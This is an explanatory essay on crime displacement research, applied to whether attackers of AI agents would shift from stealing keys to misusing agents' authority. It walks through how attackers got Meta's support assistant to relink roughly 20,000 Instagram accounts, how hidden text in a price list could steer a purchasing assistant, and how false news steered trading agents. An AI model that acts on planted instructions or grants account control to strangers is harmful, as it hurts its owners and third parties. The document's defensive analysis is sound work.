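When a target stops paying, some offenders give up and others move to another place, target or method, which criminologists call displacement. In the largest review of situational prevention projects, about a quarter of the tests for displacement found signs of it, and where researchers could measure its size, it usually cancelled only part of the reduction in crime. But nearly half of these tests checked only whether crime had moved to another place. Researchers know much less about switches to a different target or method, which are the more likely responses when an AI agent has nothing left to steal.

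### Ways to move

Criminologists usually distinguish five types of displacement. The examples in this table come from Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, a review of 55 studies.

| Type | What offenders change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Time | After Detroit required juveniles to stay at home at night, the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13% to 22% |
| Spatial | Place | After four London Underground stations installed cameras, some thefts and robberies moved to stations without them |
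| Target | Victim or object | After a British law required steering locks on new cars, the risk of theft almost doubled for older cars |
| Tactical | Method | After London post offices put screens between staff and customers, more robbers threatened staff with guns |
| Offence | Type of crime | After a Dutch city acted against thefts from cars, some offenders turned to shoplifting or stealing bicycles |

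An offender can make several of these changes at once. Some researchers add a sixth type, in which new offenders take over from those who have stopped. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives an example from the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after security improved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this sixth type "replacement", because it reserves "displacement" for changes that existing offenders make to keep offending.

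Spatial displacement has no close equivalent for AI agents, because there are no neighbouring streets for an attacker to move to. An attacker who finds that an agent holds no keys might try another company's agent (target displacement) or get the same agent to spend its user's money (tactical displacement).

Prevention can succeed even when it causes displacement. Robberies at the London post offices fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, and threatening staff through a screen often didn't work.

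### Is there a fixed amount of crime?

The most pessimistic view is that offenders will commit about the same number of crimes whatever anyone does, so preventing one crime only causes another. Barnes (1995), in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, had trouble finding anyone who defended this view in print. Most accounts of it had come from supporters of situational prevention, who wanted to refute it. According to Hesseling, the view rests on three premises: people want to commit crimes just as much when it becomes harder, they are flexible enough to commit many kinds of crime, and they never run out of suitable targets.

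Interviews with offenders only partly support the premises. Bennett and Wright interviewed 128 imprisoned burglars. Nearly half said nothing had ever stopped them from completing a burglary. Of the others, 43% said they had committed the crime elsewhere, 41% said they had given up at least for a while, and the rest said it depended on the circumstances. Dutch burglars seemed more persistent. Of those who had failed to break into a house, 72% said they had chosen another target. When asked what they would do if they could not complete a burglary, only 4% said they would give up crime altogether.

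These figures probably exaggerate displacement among offenders in general, because people in prison for burglary tend to be more committed than most. Barnes also doubts that answers to hypothetical questions reliably predict what offenders would do.

According to rational choice theory, displacement depends on whether another crime is worth the effort and risk. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, used the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features that make a crime attractive to a particular offender, such as the skill it requires and what it pays. Two crimes in the same legal category can differ enough in these properties to be poor substitutes for each other.

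Motorcycle theft in Germany is a standard example. In 1980 Germany began fining motorcyclists who rode without a helmet, so a thief without one risked attracting the police. Motorcycle thefts fell, while car thefts rose only slightly and bicycle thefts declined. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither cars nor bicycles offered the same thrills, that cars were harder to steal, and that bicycles were less useful for getting around.

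This explanation is plausible, but it is easier to explain why motorcycle thieves didn't switch to cars once we know they didn't. If car thefts had risen sharply, someone could have explained the rise by saying that cars and motorcycles both provide fast transport. Researchers can use the theory to predict displacement only if they identify what offenders want before the measure takes effect.

John Eck's idea of familiarity decay is that the less an offender knows about an alternative, the less likely they are to try it. Displaced crime should therefore stay close to the original place and involve similar targets and methods. Barnes gives the example of a cheque forger who turns to credit-card fraud. The two crimes have much in common, but the forger is more likely to fail or be caught during the first few attempts.

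Barnes concludes from this that a measure requiring only a small adjustment may teach offenders a new skill and make them more versatile. It would be better to force a large change at once, or to keep blocking each new method before offenders become comfortable with it. This argument is theoretical and not based on an experiment.

### Better and worse outcomes

Criminologists call displacement benign when it does less harm than the original crime, and malign when it does more. If a project prevents 100 crimes in one area but causes 50 similar ones elsewhere, there are still 50 fewer crimes. Displacement can also be benign if robbers turn to petty theft, or if crime spreads more evenly instead of repeatedly hurting the same few people.

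German bank robberies are an example of malign displacement, in which offenders shift to more harmful crimes. When banks improved their security, some robbers turned to other businesses, such as drugstores, and used more violence. Robbers did not switch to unprotected banks. The researcher who studied these robberies thought drugstore owners might be more likely to resist because the property was their own. In Switzerland, by contrast, bulletproof screens in banks reduced violence during robberies.

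Even complete displacement can benefit whoever has the protection. Barnes points out that air travellers are glad of airport security even if terrorists have turned to other kinds of attack. Similarly, a company that removes the keys from its agents may have fewer thefts because attackers have moved to a competitor. The company would record a success, although the total number of thefts had not changed.

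### When unprotected targets benefit too

Clarke and Weisburd describe two ways in which a measure can reduce crime against targets it doesn't cover. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how widely the risk of being caught has increased. A bus company in northern England put working cameras on two of its 80 buses and dummy cameras on three others. It also took one of the camera buses around local schools. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because children didn't know which buses had cameras.

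Offenders are discouraged when they conclude that a type of crime is no longer worth the effort, even if their risk of being caught has not changed. This may have happened on the Kirkholt estate, where removing coin meters from burgled homes made burgling a random house less profitable, which may have protected the homes that still had meters.

An American study of parking meters found a similar effect among drivers who paid with slugs, or fake coins. When a city installed meters that rejected slugs, drivers also used fewer of them in areas that still had the old meters. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that drivers had accepted that slugs were less useful and stopped carrying them.

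Removing keys from some AI agents would not make attackers more likely to be caught, so it could protect other agents only through discouragement.

Most early examples of diffusion are weak evidence, because researchers noticed them while studying something else. Results can also conflict. One study found that crime fell both at London Underground stations with cameras and at nearby stations without them, which suggests diffusion. Another study, published a year later, reported the displacement shown in the table above.

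### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention. Many evaluations included several tests, for instance by looking separately at neighbouring streets and at other types of crime. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results:

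| Type | Tests | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Overall, displacement and diffusion were about equally common, but only because so many of the tests were spatial. Diffusion was more common than displacement in the spatial tests and less common in every other type. Of the 129 tests of target and tactical changes, which matter most for agents, 37 found displacement, 25 found diffusion, and at least 67 found neither.

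If displacement and diffusion were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 37 to 25 would occur by chance about one time in six. Some of the tests also come from the same evaluation, which makes the result less certain, and researchers may have looked for a change of target mainly where they expected one. The table therefore does not establish that target and tactical displacement are more common than diffusion, though it does show that the encouraging results for neighbouring streets may not apply to other kinds of change.

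These figures count tests rather than measure how much crime moved, so a test that found five extra burglaries counts the same as one that found 500. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to compare the size of displacement with the reduction in crime at the target, and only for spatial displacement. They used the weighted displacement quotient, a ratio comparing the change in crime near a protected target with the change at the target. When crime moved, the increase nearby was on average smaller than the reduction at the target. The review has no such estimate for changes of target or method.

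The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the underlying studies had designs too weak to support a confident conclusion, and that a few reported displacement or diffusion without providing data. It recommends using the percentages only as a general guide.

Little of this evidence concerns reward removal. Hesseling classified only three of 55 studies as attempts to reduce rewards alone. Two examined property marking. One of these found that burglary had moved to other areas, and the other found no displacement. The third was the New York study of exact fares on buses. Hesseling counted it as displacement because subway robberies grew faster afterwards, although its researchers thought that most bus robberies had not moved to the subway.

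### Why another review found so much more

CREST reviewed studies published up to March 2021 and reported much higher figures. Displacement appeared in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%), and diffusion in 30 of the 33 that looked for it (91%).

The main reason for the difference is probably that CREST counted whole studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted individual tests. If each test has a 26% chance of finding displacement, a study with three independent tests has a 59% chance of finding it at least once. The evaluations in Guerette and Bowers's review averaged between five and six tests each.

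The two reviews also selected studies differently. CREST used only peer-reviewed studies and included those on police patrols, while Guerette and Bowers included government reports and left out projects that relied mainly on targeted policing.

CREST concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but its percentages are a poor basis for comparing the two. They come from different sets of studies, and researchers may be more likely to look for diffusion when they have already noticed crime falling nearby. The review also found little evidence on the changes that matter for agents. Of the 38 studies that found displacement, 28 found spatial displacement and only one found target displacement. In that study, burglars broke into more businesses after residents marked their property.

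### Larger areas and newer studies

Most studies look for displacement within a few streets. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of measures covering larger areas, where offenders would have to travel further to avoid them. In the 20 studies whose results could be combined, crime fell significantly where the measures applied, with no significant overall evidence that crime moved to surrounding areas or that the benefits spread to them. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews and concluded that place-focused measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

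Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, examined 3,423 police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, in 2012 and 2013. At each one, officers blocked part of a street for five or six hours and searched about 100 vehicles. Violent crime fell by 35% on average during the roadblocks. It rose by 6% immediately after the police left, but a further fall two or three days later cancelled out that rise. Carvalho and Guerra found no displacement to areas within 1.5 kilometres, and thought the unpredictable timing and location of the roadblocks might have helped prevent it.

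An experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results. Over eight months, the city increased police patrols, public services such as street lighting and rubbish collection, or both on some of 1,919 street segments. The extra patrols had almost no effect on crime in the streets that received them, and the researchers estimated that about 872 crimes had moved to nearby streets. *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025) still calls the research on such effects inconclusive.

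The roadblocks in Fortaleza and the extra patrols in Bogotá were temporary, so an offender could wait for the police to leave. Waiting would not help an attacker whose target has permanently lost its keys. Temporal displacement should therefore be less of a concern when the reward is removed, but these studies provide little evidence about whether the attacker would choose a different target or method.

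### Who is likely to move

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing identifies three predictors of displacement: the offender's motivation, their familiarity with the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are nearby.

Career criminals are more likely to move than people who take an easy opportunity, and people who offend for money are more likely to look for something that pays about as well. For example, intensive policing and road closures almost ended street prostitution in Finsbury Park, London, with little displacement. The researcher thought this was because many of the women were only marginally committed to the work. A similar approach in another part of London moved prostitution to other places and times, because the women there were much more committed.

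Addiction can be a strong motive for crime, but it doesn't make people commit a fixed number of crimes. In a study of 30 active burglars who were addicted to drugs, those who abandoned a planned burglary sometimes found another house to burgle. Just as often, they borrowed money, shoplifted or sold something they had obtained legally.

Offenders who know other targets and methods are more likely to move to them, and to do so sooner. But offenders can also learn new ones. In one study of imprisoned armed robbers, most of those who said they had given up armed robbery had moved to other crimes they considered less dangerous. Occasional robbers favoured fraud, and regular robbers favoured drug dealing.

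Nearby opportunities matter most clearly when some targets are protected and similar ones are not. An Australian study found that a bank branch was more likely to be attacked when more of its local competitors employed guards. Hesseling noticed that most projects without displacement had covered an entire neighbourhood, city or country. Offenders there may have had no unprotected targets within reach, or researchers may have had fewer unprotected targets to check.

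The person behind the fake $3 developer licence seems likely to move to another target, because they want money, already know how to write hidden instructions, and could use the same text on any agent that can pay. A prankster, by contrast, would have no reason to stop or move if agents no longer had keys.

### What the studies could have missed

Displacement can take time because even highly motivated offenders may need to explore new areas or learn new skills. An evaluation that ends after a few months may therefore record a fall in crime and miss a later rise elsewhere. Studies also define displacement over different periods. Bennett and Wright counted a burglar as displaced only if they would normally commit another offence on the same day. At the other extreme, Barnes suggests that displacement could span generations. If security systems make burgling banks so difficult that young offenders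 never learn how, and they rob convenience stores instead, the change might take decades to appear.

Displacement can also be too small to detect. Weisburd and Green (1995), in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, looked for it after an experiment in Minneapolis, where police increased patrols at 55 of 110 places with frequent crime. Emergency calls about crime fell by 19% at those 55 places and by 6% at the other 55. At one place with a significant drop, there were 49 fewer calls, but the surrounding two blocks had 1,116 calls in a year. If all 49 had moved there, that total would have risen by only 4.4%, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

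Diffusion can also hide displacement. If some offenders move into the surrounding blocks while the same number leave, the total stays the same. Weisburd and Green warned that such studies may be biased towards finding no displacement. Researchers usually design them to test whether a measure works, and look for displacement only afterwards.

Offenders may also scatter into different crimes. Ken Pease, quoted by Clarke and Weisburd, pointed out that even total displacement would be undetectable if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that offenders may move to a district whose records researchers cannot get, or to crimes that are rarely reported or hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

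Displaced crime can make a measure look more effective than it is. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) revisits a well-known study that compared car thefts on blocks with and without police protection. If ten thefts moved from the protected blocks to the comparison blocks, the difference between the two groups would grow by 20, even though the police had prevented no thefts. The 2026 paper therefore also uses comparison blocks further away, where displaced thefts are less likely to have gone.

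Whether a study finds displacement can also depend on the statistical method. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reanalysed a policing experiment in which the original researchers had found no significant displacement of violent crime. The new test found some displacement of violent crime within 125 metres, but only at a looser significance threshold than researchers normally use. It found no displacement of property crime.

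Barnes notes that published evaluations lean towards successes, and Hesseling's summary may also be too favourable. Hesseling writes that no study reported complete displacement, but the review describes two studies, one of steering locks and one of extra police in New York, in which displacement "offset" the reduction in crime.

Researchers can also overestimate displacement, because crime near a protected area may rise for unrelated reasons. In Newport News, Virginia, police closed a street market for marijuana, and some people claimed it had moved to another street. The other market was much smaller and sold heroin, and none of the former marijuana dealers worked there.

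## Would attackers stop robbing the agent and misuse its authority instead?

Some attackers would probably switch to misusing an agent's authority wherever its permissions still offered a way to make money. A credential broker keeps an attacker from copying a key, but an attacker who steers the agent can still get the broker to use it. In 2026 people took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by misusing the authority of Meta's support assistant, so authority alone is enough to attract attackers. But nothing indicates that these attackers had given up stealing keys. The prediction that attackers will switch rests on other crimes, mainly car theft. Some car thieves began breaking into homes for car keys, but car thefts still fell sharply overall.

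### What the purchasing assistant could still do

The bicycle repair firm's assistant now has almost nothing to steal. A broker holds its cloud key and allows only stock look-ups, its mailbox contains 90 days of suppliers' emails, and the accounting software pays only approved suppliers, up to $300 a day. But the assistant still chooses what to buy and writes emails in the firm's name. An attacker could use that authority in several ways:

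| Misuse | Who gains | Why the payment limit doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one approved supplier | That supplier | Each payment is within the limit |
| Ordering parts on credit for delivery elsewhere | Whoever collects the parts | The firm pays nothing until the invoice arrives |
| Asking a supplier to send a refund to a new bank account | Whoever owns the account | The supplier makes the payment |
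| Cancelling orders before a busy week | A rival shop, or someone demanding money to stop | The firm makes no payment |

The first of these could be worth more to an attacker than theft. Suppose the firm buys $60,000 worth of parts a year, and hidden text in a supplier's price list leads the assistant to pay 5% more than it needs to. The supplier gains $3,000 a year, over eight times the $350 that an attacker could take from the protected assistant before the owner's evening check. The owner might check the orders every evening and not notice the overcharge, because they would show only brake pads from a familiar company.

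A dishonest supplier is unlikely to also be a key thief, because it can already collect money by overcharging for brake pads on ordinary invoices. A thief who could sell a cloud key can't switch to overcharging without brake pads to supply. If misuse becomes the main problem after a firm removes its keys, it may be because the thieves have left and only the dishonest suppliers remain.

### Why a thief might switch

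An attacker may be able to switch from stealing a key to placing a false order with little change of method. Both require getting the agent to read planted text and act on it, so an attacker whose text already works could replace the request for a key with a request for a purchase. If offenders prefer alternatives close to what they already know, as Eck's idea of familiarity decay suggests, this is an easy next step.

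The reward is harder to collect when an attacker misuses an agent's authority than when he steals from it. A thief can sell a stolen key to a stranger, who can use it without dealing with the agent. An attacker who gets the agent to order goods needs a delivery address, and one who gets it to send payments needs an account that the firm's software will accept. He also has to find something valuable that the agent is allowed to do, which may be different for every firm.

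Removing the keys doesn't make misuse more profitable. An attacker who could easily both steal from the agent and misuse its authority would already be doing both, and would lose only the income from theft. Misuse would increase only if something had been holding it back, such as a shortage of time or the fear that a strange order would lead the firm to discover the theft.

Suppose an attacker can make $20 an hour by stealing keys from agents, $10 by phishing people and $8 by misusing agents' authority. Once the keys are gone, the attacker will turn to phishing. If misuse paid $12 an hour instead, the attacker would stay with the agents and change methods. Criminologists have seldom measured such changes of method, and only 11 of the 49 tests in Guerette and Bowers's review found one.

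### Instagram accounts for the asking

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram users that could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers soon found that it would help them get into other people's accounts.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method, based on a video that pro-Iran hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town. The attacker then asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password.

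Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, so the attacks went on for about six weeks. Attackers could not take over accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended." A separate part of the system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but a bug stopped it from doing so properly, so the system sent password reset links to addresses unconnected to the account instead of rejecting the requests.

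Some outlets give a higher number, as in Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). The figure comes from internal Meta documents that *The New York Times* saw. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) explains that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts and that the attackers got into about 20,000 of them. The two figures are compatible because Meta's letter counts only people whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Many of the other 14,000 may have had two-factor authentication, though the published reports don't explain the difference.

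Even 20,225 may be slightly too high. In its letter, Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reports it as a minimum.

Some attackers posted pro-Iran messages from the Obama White House's dormant account and the account of a senior US Space Force official. Others wanted the usernames. Isaac and Tan report that attackers took over and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. The hackers claimed on their Telegram channel that a number of short usernames they had taken could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total. That figure may be exaggerated, but there is an established trade in such names, and buyers include cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives.

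As far as the published accounts show, nobody stole anything from the assistant. It was valuable to attackers because it could give them control of other people's accounts, which they could keep or sell. A broker that hid all of Meta's internal keys from the assistant would have made no difference, since the attackers never asked for a key.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* compares the assistant to Hardy's compiler, which also did what its programmers intended, but for someone who lacked the authority. The article argues that a human support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. Some would have, but criminals deceive support workers too, as the security researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security. The assistant's more obvious disadvantage was that anyone could repeat a successful trick thousands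 of times.

Willison thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the attackers just asked the assistant for what they wanted. Training the assistant to ignore instructions hidden in web pages would not have helped, because the attack didn't use any. A more suspicious assistant might have refused some requests, but people who really have lost access to their accounts make the same request, often because they can no longer use their old email address.

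The case is good evidence that an agent's authority is enough to attract attackers. It is not evidence that they switched from stealing from agents, because Meta had not recently removed anything they had been stealing from its agents. Account thieves had previously tricked owners with deceptive messages and fake password resets. If the same people were responsible, they probably switched to asking the assistant because it was easier.

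### False news for trading agents

An attacker may be able to profit from an agent's authority without giving it any instructions. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested agents that read the news and decide whether to buy or sell shares. The imagined attacker could only post text where an agent's news feed would pick it up.

Most of the tests used a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, with market data for 15 American stocks. Ordinary prompt injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its instructions, changed its decision 14% of the time. False news changed it 62% of the time. Two false reports of about 30 words each, one of a chief executive's arrest and the other of a finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue, succeeded in every run on all 15 stocks.

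Part of the gap comes from the choice of injections, because some tried to misuse tools and this agent had none. Excluding those injections raises the rate for prompt injection to 16%, still far below 62%. The agent resisted orders that conflicted with its job, but its job included acting on news. It also judged the news largely by its style. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story, the story's success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same.

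The attacks also worked on more capable models. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 46% of tests when a false story looked like an ordinary headline. Newer models might do better, but a model cannot verify from the text alone that an executive has really been arrested, so it needs another source.

In a simulation with past share prices, each false story led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the direction the attacker wanted. The attacker would not receive this money, and would have to trade in the same shares to profit. For instance, they could short sell, which means selling borrowed shares before posting bad news, then buying them back once the agents had sold theirs and the price had fallen.

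Wang and Saxena estimate that the attacker gains very roughly $10 for each agent that reads the post. They calculated this from how far orders usually move prices rather than measuring it. An attacker with a brokerage account would hardly bother for one agent, but if 10,000 agents read the same feed, a post that costs less than a cent to write would be worth about $100,000.

An attacker can gain without the owner losing money. After two months of false good news, the simulated accounts held an average of $1,309 more than they would have without it, mostly because one stock did very well. False bad news cost them an average of $309. An owner who checked only the balance might be pleased with the agent even though someone else was steering it.

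Hiding the agent's brokerage password would not reduce the attacker's gain, which comes from the market. The experiment therefore supports the argument that attackers can profit from an agent's authority even when there is nothing to steal. But it measured how agents respond to false news and did not follow real attackers, so it does not show whether people who steal keys would take up share trading. Most would need money and skills they may not have.

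### From car locks to car keys

Car theft is the best-documented example of thieves changing their method to get around security. An electronic immobiliser stops an engine from starting without the right key, so a thief cannot start the car by connecting its wires. Manufacturers began fitting immobilisers to ordinary cars in Britain in about 1991, and the law required them in new cars from 1998.

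*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a report for the British Home Office, compared vehicle theft in seven countries, counting England and Wales as one. Recorded thefts fell by between 34% and 46% in the five years after immobilisers had reached half of all vehicles. The fall in England and Wales was 41%, but thefts there had been falling since 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had an immobiliser, so there must have been other causes too. The report tentatively attributed between a quarter and a half of the total fall to immobilisers.

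Some thieves switched to older cars without immobilisers, and others went after the keys. *The Key to Auto Theft* (Copes and Cherbonneau, 2006) describes, from the thieves' point of view, how they adapted to better security by obtaining keys illegally, including by breaking into owners' homes. *Car Key Burglaries*, an analysis by Carden, a senior police officer in Merseyside, reports that burglars took a vehicle in 6% of burglaries in England and Wales in 2008. In Merseyside the figure was 13.3% in 2010. According to a parliamentary answer cited by Auto Express, thieves took 18,500 cars with stolen keys in 2008.

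Thieves' methods appear to have changed sharply as vehicle crime fell. In 1995 they forced the locks of 65% of the vehicles they stole. By 2013–14 they used the key for 46% of stolen cars, according to Honest John's *Almost half of all car thefts involve a stolen key* (2016), an article on a British motoring website. The 2013–14 figure is a share of a much smaller total, since vehicle crime had fallen to 22% of its 1995 level, according to Morgan and colleagues.

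A rough calculation assumes that car thefts fell as fast as vehicle crime in general. For every 100 cars stolen in 1995, 22 would then have been stolen in 2013–14, about ten of them with the key. Even if thieves had never used a key in 1995, thefts by other methods would have fallen by 88 while thefts with a key rose by ten, so thefts with a key would have replaced about one in nine of the thefts that stopped.

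That comparison overstates the effect of immobilisers, because they caused only part of the fall. If they caused a quarter to a half of it, they reduced thefts by 20 to 39 after allowing for any switch to keys. Adding back the ten thefts with a key suggests that between a fifth and a third of the thefts they blocked happened anyway, using keys. The true share is probably lower, since some thieves already used keys in 1995.

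Stealing keys has remained common. Honest John's *1 in 5 stolen cars taken using looted keys* (2023) reports that thieves got the keys through burglary or robbery in 22% of car thefts, or more than 28,500 a year. The earlier figure of 46% for 2013–14 covered any use of the key, however the thief had obtained it, so the lower figure doesn't mean that stealing keys had become half as common.

The new method could be worse for victims, because a thief who might once have taken a car from the street now entered someone's home or confronted the driver. Morgan and colleagues concluded that better security had deterred all but the most committed offenders, and that some of those who remained had turned to these more harmful methods.

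Official figures could also hide the change. Auto Express complained that the 92,057 vehicle thefts counted in 2011–12 were a serious underestimate, because police recorded the theft of a car with keys from a house as a burglary. A company that counted only keys stolen from its agents could make the same mistake. It would see thefts fall and might record the false orders as ordinary purchases.

### People who already have access

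Bank fraud is closer to the misuse of an agent. A stronger login makes it harder for a criminal to get into someone's bank account, but in authorised payment fraud the criminal persuades the customer to send the money, perhaps by posing as the bank or as a builder with an unpaid bill. The customer logs in and passes every check, so the criminal never needs the password. A purchasing assistant that pays a false invoice is in much the same position as that customer.

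Criminals can still steal from people protected by strong logins by persuading them to hand over the money, but the existence of this fraud doesn't show how many criminals changed their method because of the logins. A criminal who could no longer get past the login would have a clear reason to try it. However, swindlers persuaded people to hand over money long before online banking existed, so the fraud could also have grown for other reasons, such as faster payments or cheaper ways to contact victims.

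CREST cites one study in which employees at the port of Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after security improved. They worked for port companies or government agencies, and helped smugglers by bypassing security checks or by providing information and access cards. CREST gives no figures, so it is unclear how much trafficking the new security prevented or how much continued with inside help.

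Misusing an agent's authority may be cheaper than corrupting a port employee. A smuggler has to pay or threaten the employee, who may refuse, ask for more money or go to the police. An attacker who finds text that makes an agent misuse its authority doesn't have to pay the agent, and can use the same text again.

### More effort or less reward?

In all three examples, security made the crime harder but no less rewarding. A car was worth as much with an immobiliser as without one, and the money in a bank account and the cocaine in a container also kept their value. Offenders therefore had good reason to look for another way to get the same thing. They would have less reason to do so if a developer had removed the reward itself.

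The results at Kirkholt fit this distinction, since thefts of televisions fell along with thefts of meter cash. London's phone thieves did look for another way to profit, but they could still recover value from a locked phone.

A broker can resemble either an immobiliser or the removal of a coin meter, depending on what it lets the agent do. A broker that forwards every request leaves the reward in place, as an immobiliser does, so the history of car theft is a reasonable guide to what might follow. Car theft is a poor guide to the bicycle firm's broker, because that broker allows only stock look-ups and so keeps the rented computing out of reach even for someone steering the assistant.

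Most firms will probably restrict their agents' authority only partly, because an agent that can do nothing valuable for an attacker may not do much for its owner. The comparison with car theft is therefore weaker for individual keys than for the agent as a whole, which usually keeps some authority worth misusing.

Switching may also be easier for an attacker than for a car thief. Breaking into a house while the owner is asleep takes more nerve than taking a car from the street, which may be why relatively few thieves did it. Placing a false order through an agent may be no more frightening than stealing its key. A larger share of attackers might therefore switch, but this is conjecture, and neither the Instagram attacks nor the trading experiment tests it.

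### Making authority worth less

The Instagram attacks would have failed if Meta's system had properly checked the requester's right to the account. Stack Overflow recommends making this check in ordinary software outside the model. The function that changes a recovery address should take the requester's identity from the login, which an attacker can't change by writing messages in the chat, and refuse if the logged-in user doesn't own the account.

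This works well for a refund or a change of delivery address. Account recovery is harder, because someone who is locked out cannot log in to prove who they are. Meta said it would check the email address against information it already had before sending a reset link. That should stop the attack, but people who have lost access to their old email account will need another way to prove their identity. The benefit of automated support is worth preserving, since Meta told Isaac and Tan that it had led to a 30% increase the previous year in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

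Checking the requester does little against indirect injection. When hidden text in a price list leads the bicycle firm's assistant to place an order, the request comes from the firm's own agent, which is authorised to order parts. The firm can instead limit the assistant's authority to what each task requires. In Stack Overflow's example, a token for summarising a customer's support tickets should not work for refunding the customer's last order. Similarly, while the assistant is comparing prices, it could have permission to read price lists but not to place orders or send emails.

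Such limits would prevent an attacker from turning a price comparison into a request for a refund, but the assistant could still choose the wrong supplier, because choosing a supplier is its task. The firm therefore also needs to limit how much a bad choice can cost. Its accounting software could reject any price more than 2% above a list that the owner keeps, which would cut the most a favoured supplier could overcharge on $60,000 worth of parts from $3,000 to $1,200. The owner would have to update the list whenever prices really rose, but comparing each price with the previous order instead would be less effective, because a patient supplier could add 2% every time. The firm could also count orders on credit towards its daily limit and accept deliveries only at the shop.

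A cap has to limit what attackers value. The Instagram attackers took an average of about 450 accounts a day. If Meta had allowed the assistant to send only 50 reset links a day to new addresses, most owners would have been safe, but the attackers could have used those links on the shortest usernames and kept much of the profit. A delay might have worked better. Meta could have written to the old address and waited two days before accepting the new one, which would have given owners time to object, but the delay would also have kept victims of earlier hacks out of their accounts for two more days.

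For trading agents, Wang and Saxena suggest limiting how much of a portfolio can change because of a single unconfirmed report, though they did not test this. If the limit were 10% of the agent's buying power, a false story could move $2,000 instead of $16,000, and the attacker's estimated gain might fall in proportion, from $10 to $1.25 per agent. This would protect an individual owner quite well. But an attacker who reached 10,000 agents could still make $12,500, and no owner acting alone could do much to reduce that.

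## Would attackers move to other agents, people or systems?

Some attackers would probably move. The harm to other people would depend largely on how many agents were protected and whether attackers could tell which ones. Hidden trackers in American cars reduced thefts even for owners without them. In Mexico, where people knew which models had trackers, about a fifth of the prevented thefts moved to the same models in other states. Attackers might also target the services that now hold the keys agents used to hold. Nobody has measured such moves among people who attack agents, so these predictions rest on evidence from crimes involving cars, bank cards and cash machines.

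### Hidden and advertised trackers

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When an owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 95% of stolen cars with LoJack were recovered, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall. The arrest rate was three times as high for cars with LoJack.

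Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have a LoJack tracker, so they can't avoid those cars. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) reported that car theft had fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles since LoJack went on sale there. Other changes could have contributed, but they estimated that every three trackers installed in a central city prevented one theft a year. They found no appreciable change in other crimes, so there was little sign that car thieves had switched to them.

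*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) cites Ayres and Levitt's estimate that theft fell by 60% where only 2% of cars had a tracker. At that rate, a joyrider who steals one car would have a 2% chance of taking one with a tracker, but a workshop that takes apart 50 stolen cars a year would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one, which could lead the police to the whole business. In Los Angeles alone, according to NBER, LoJack trackers led to the break-up of 53 such workshops.

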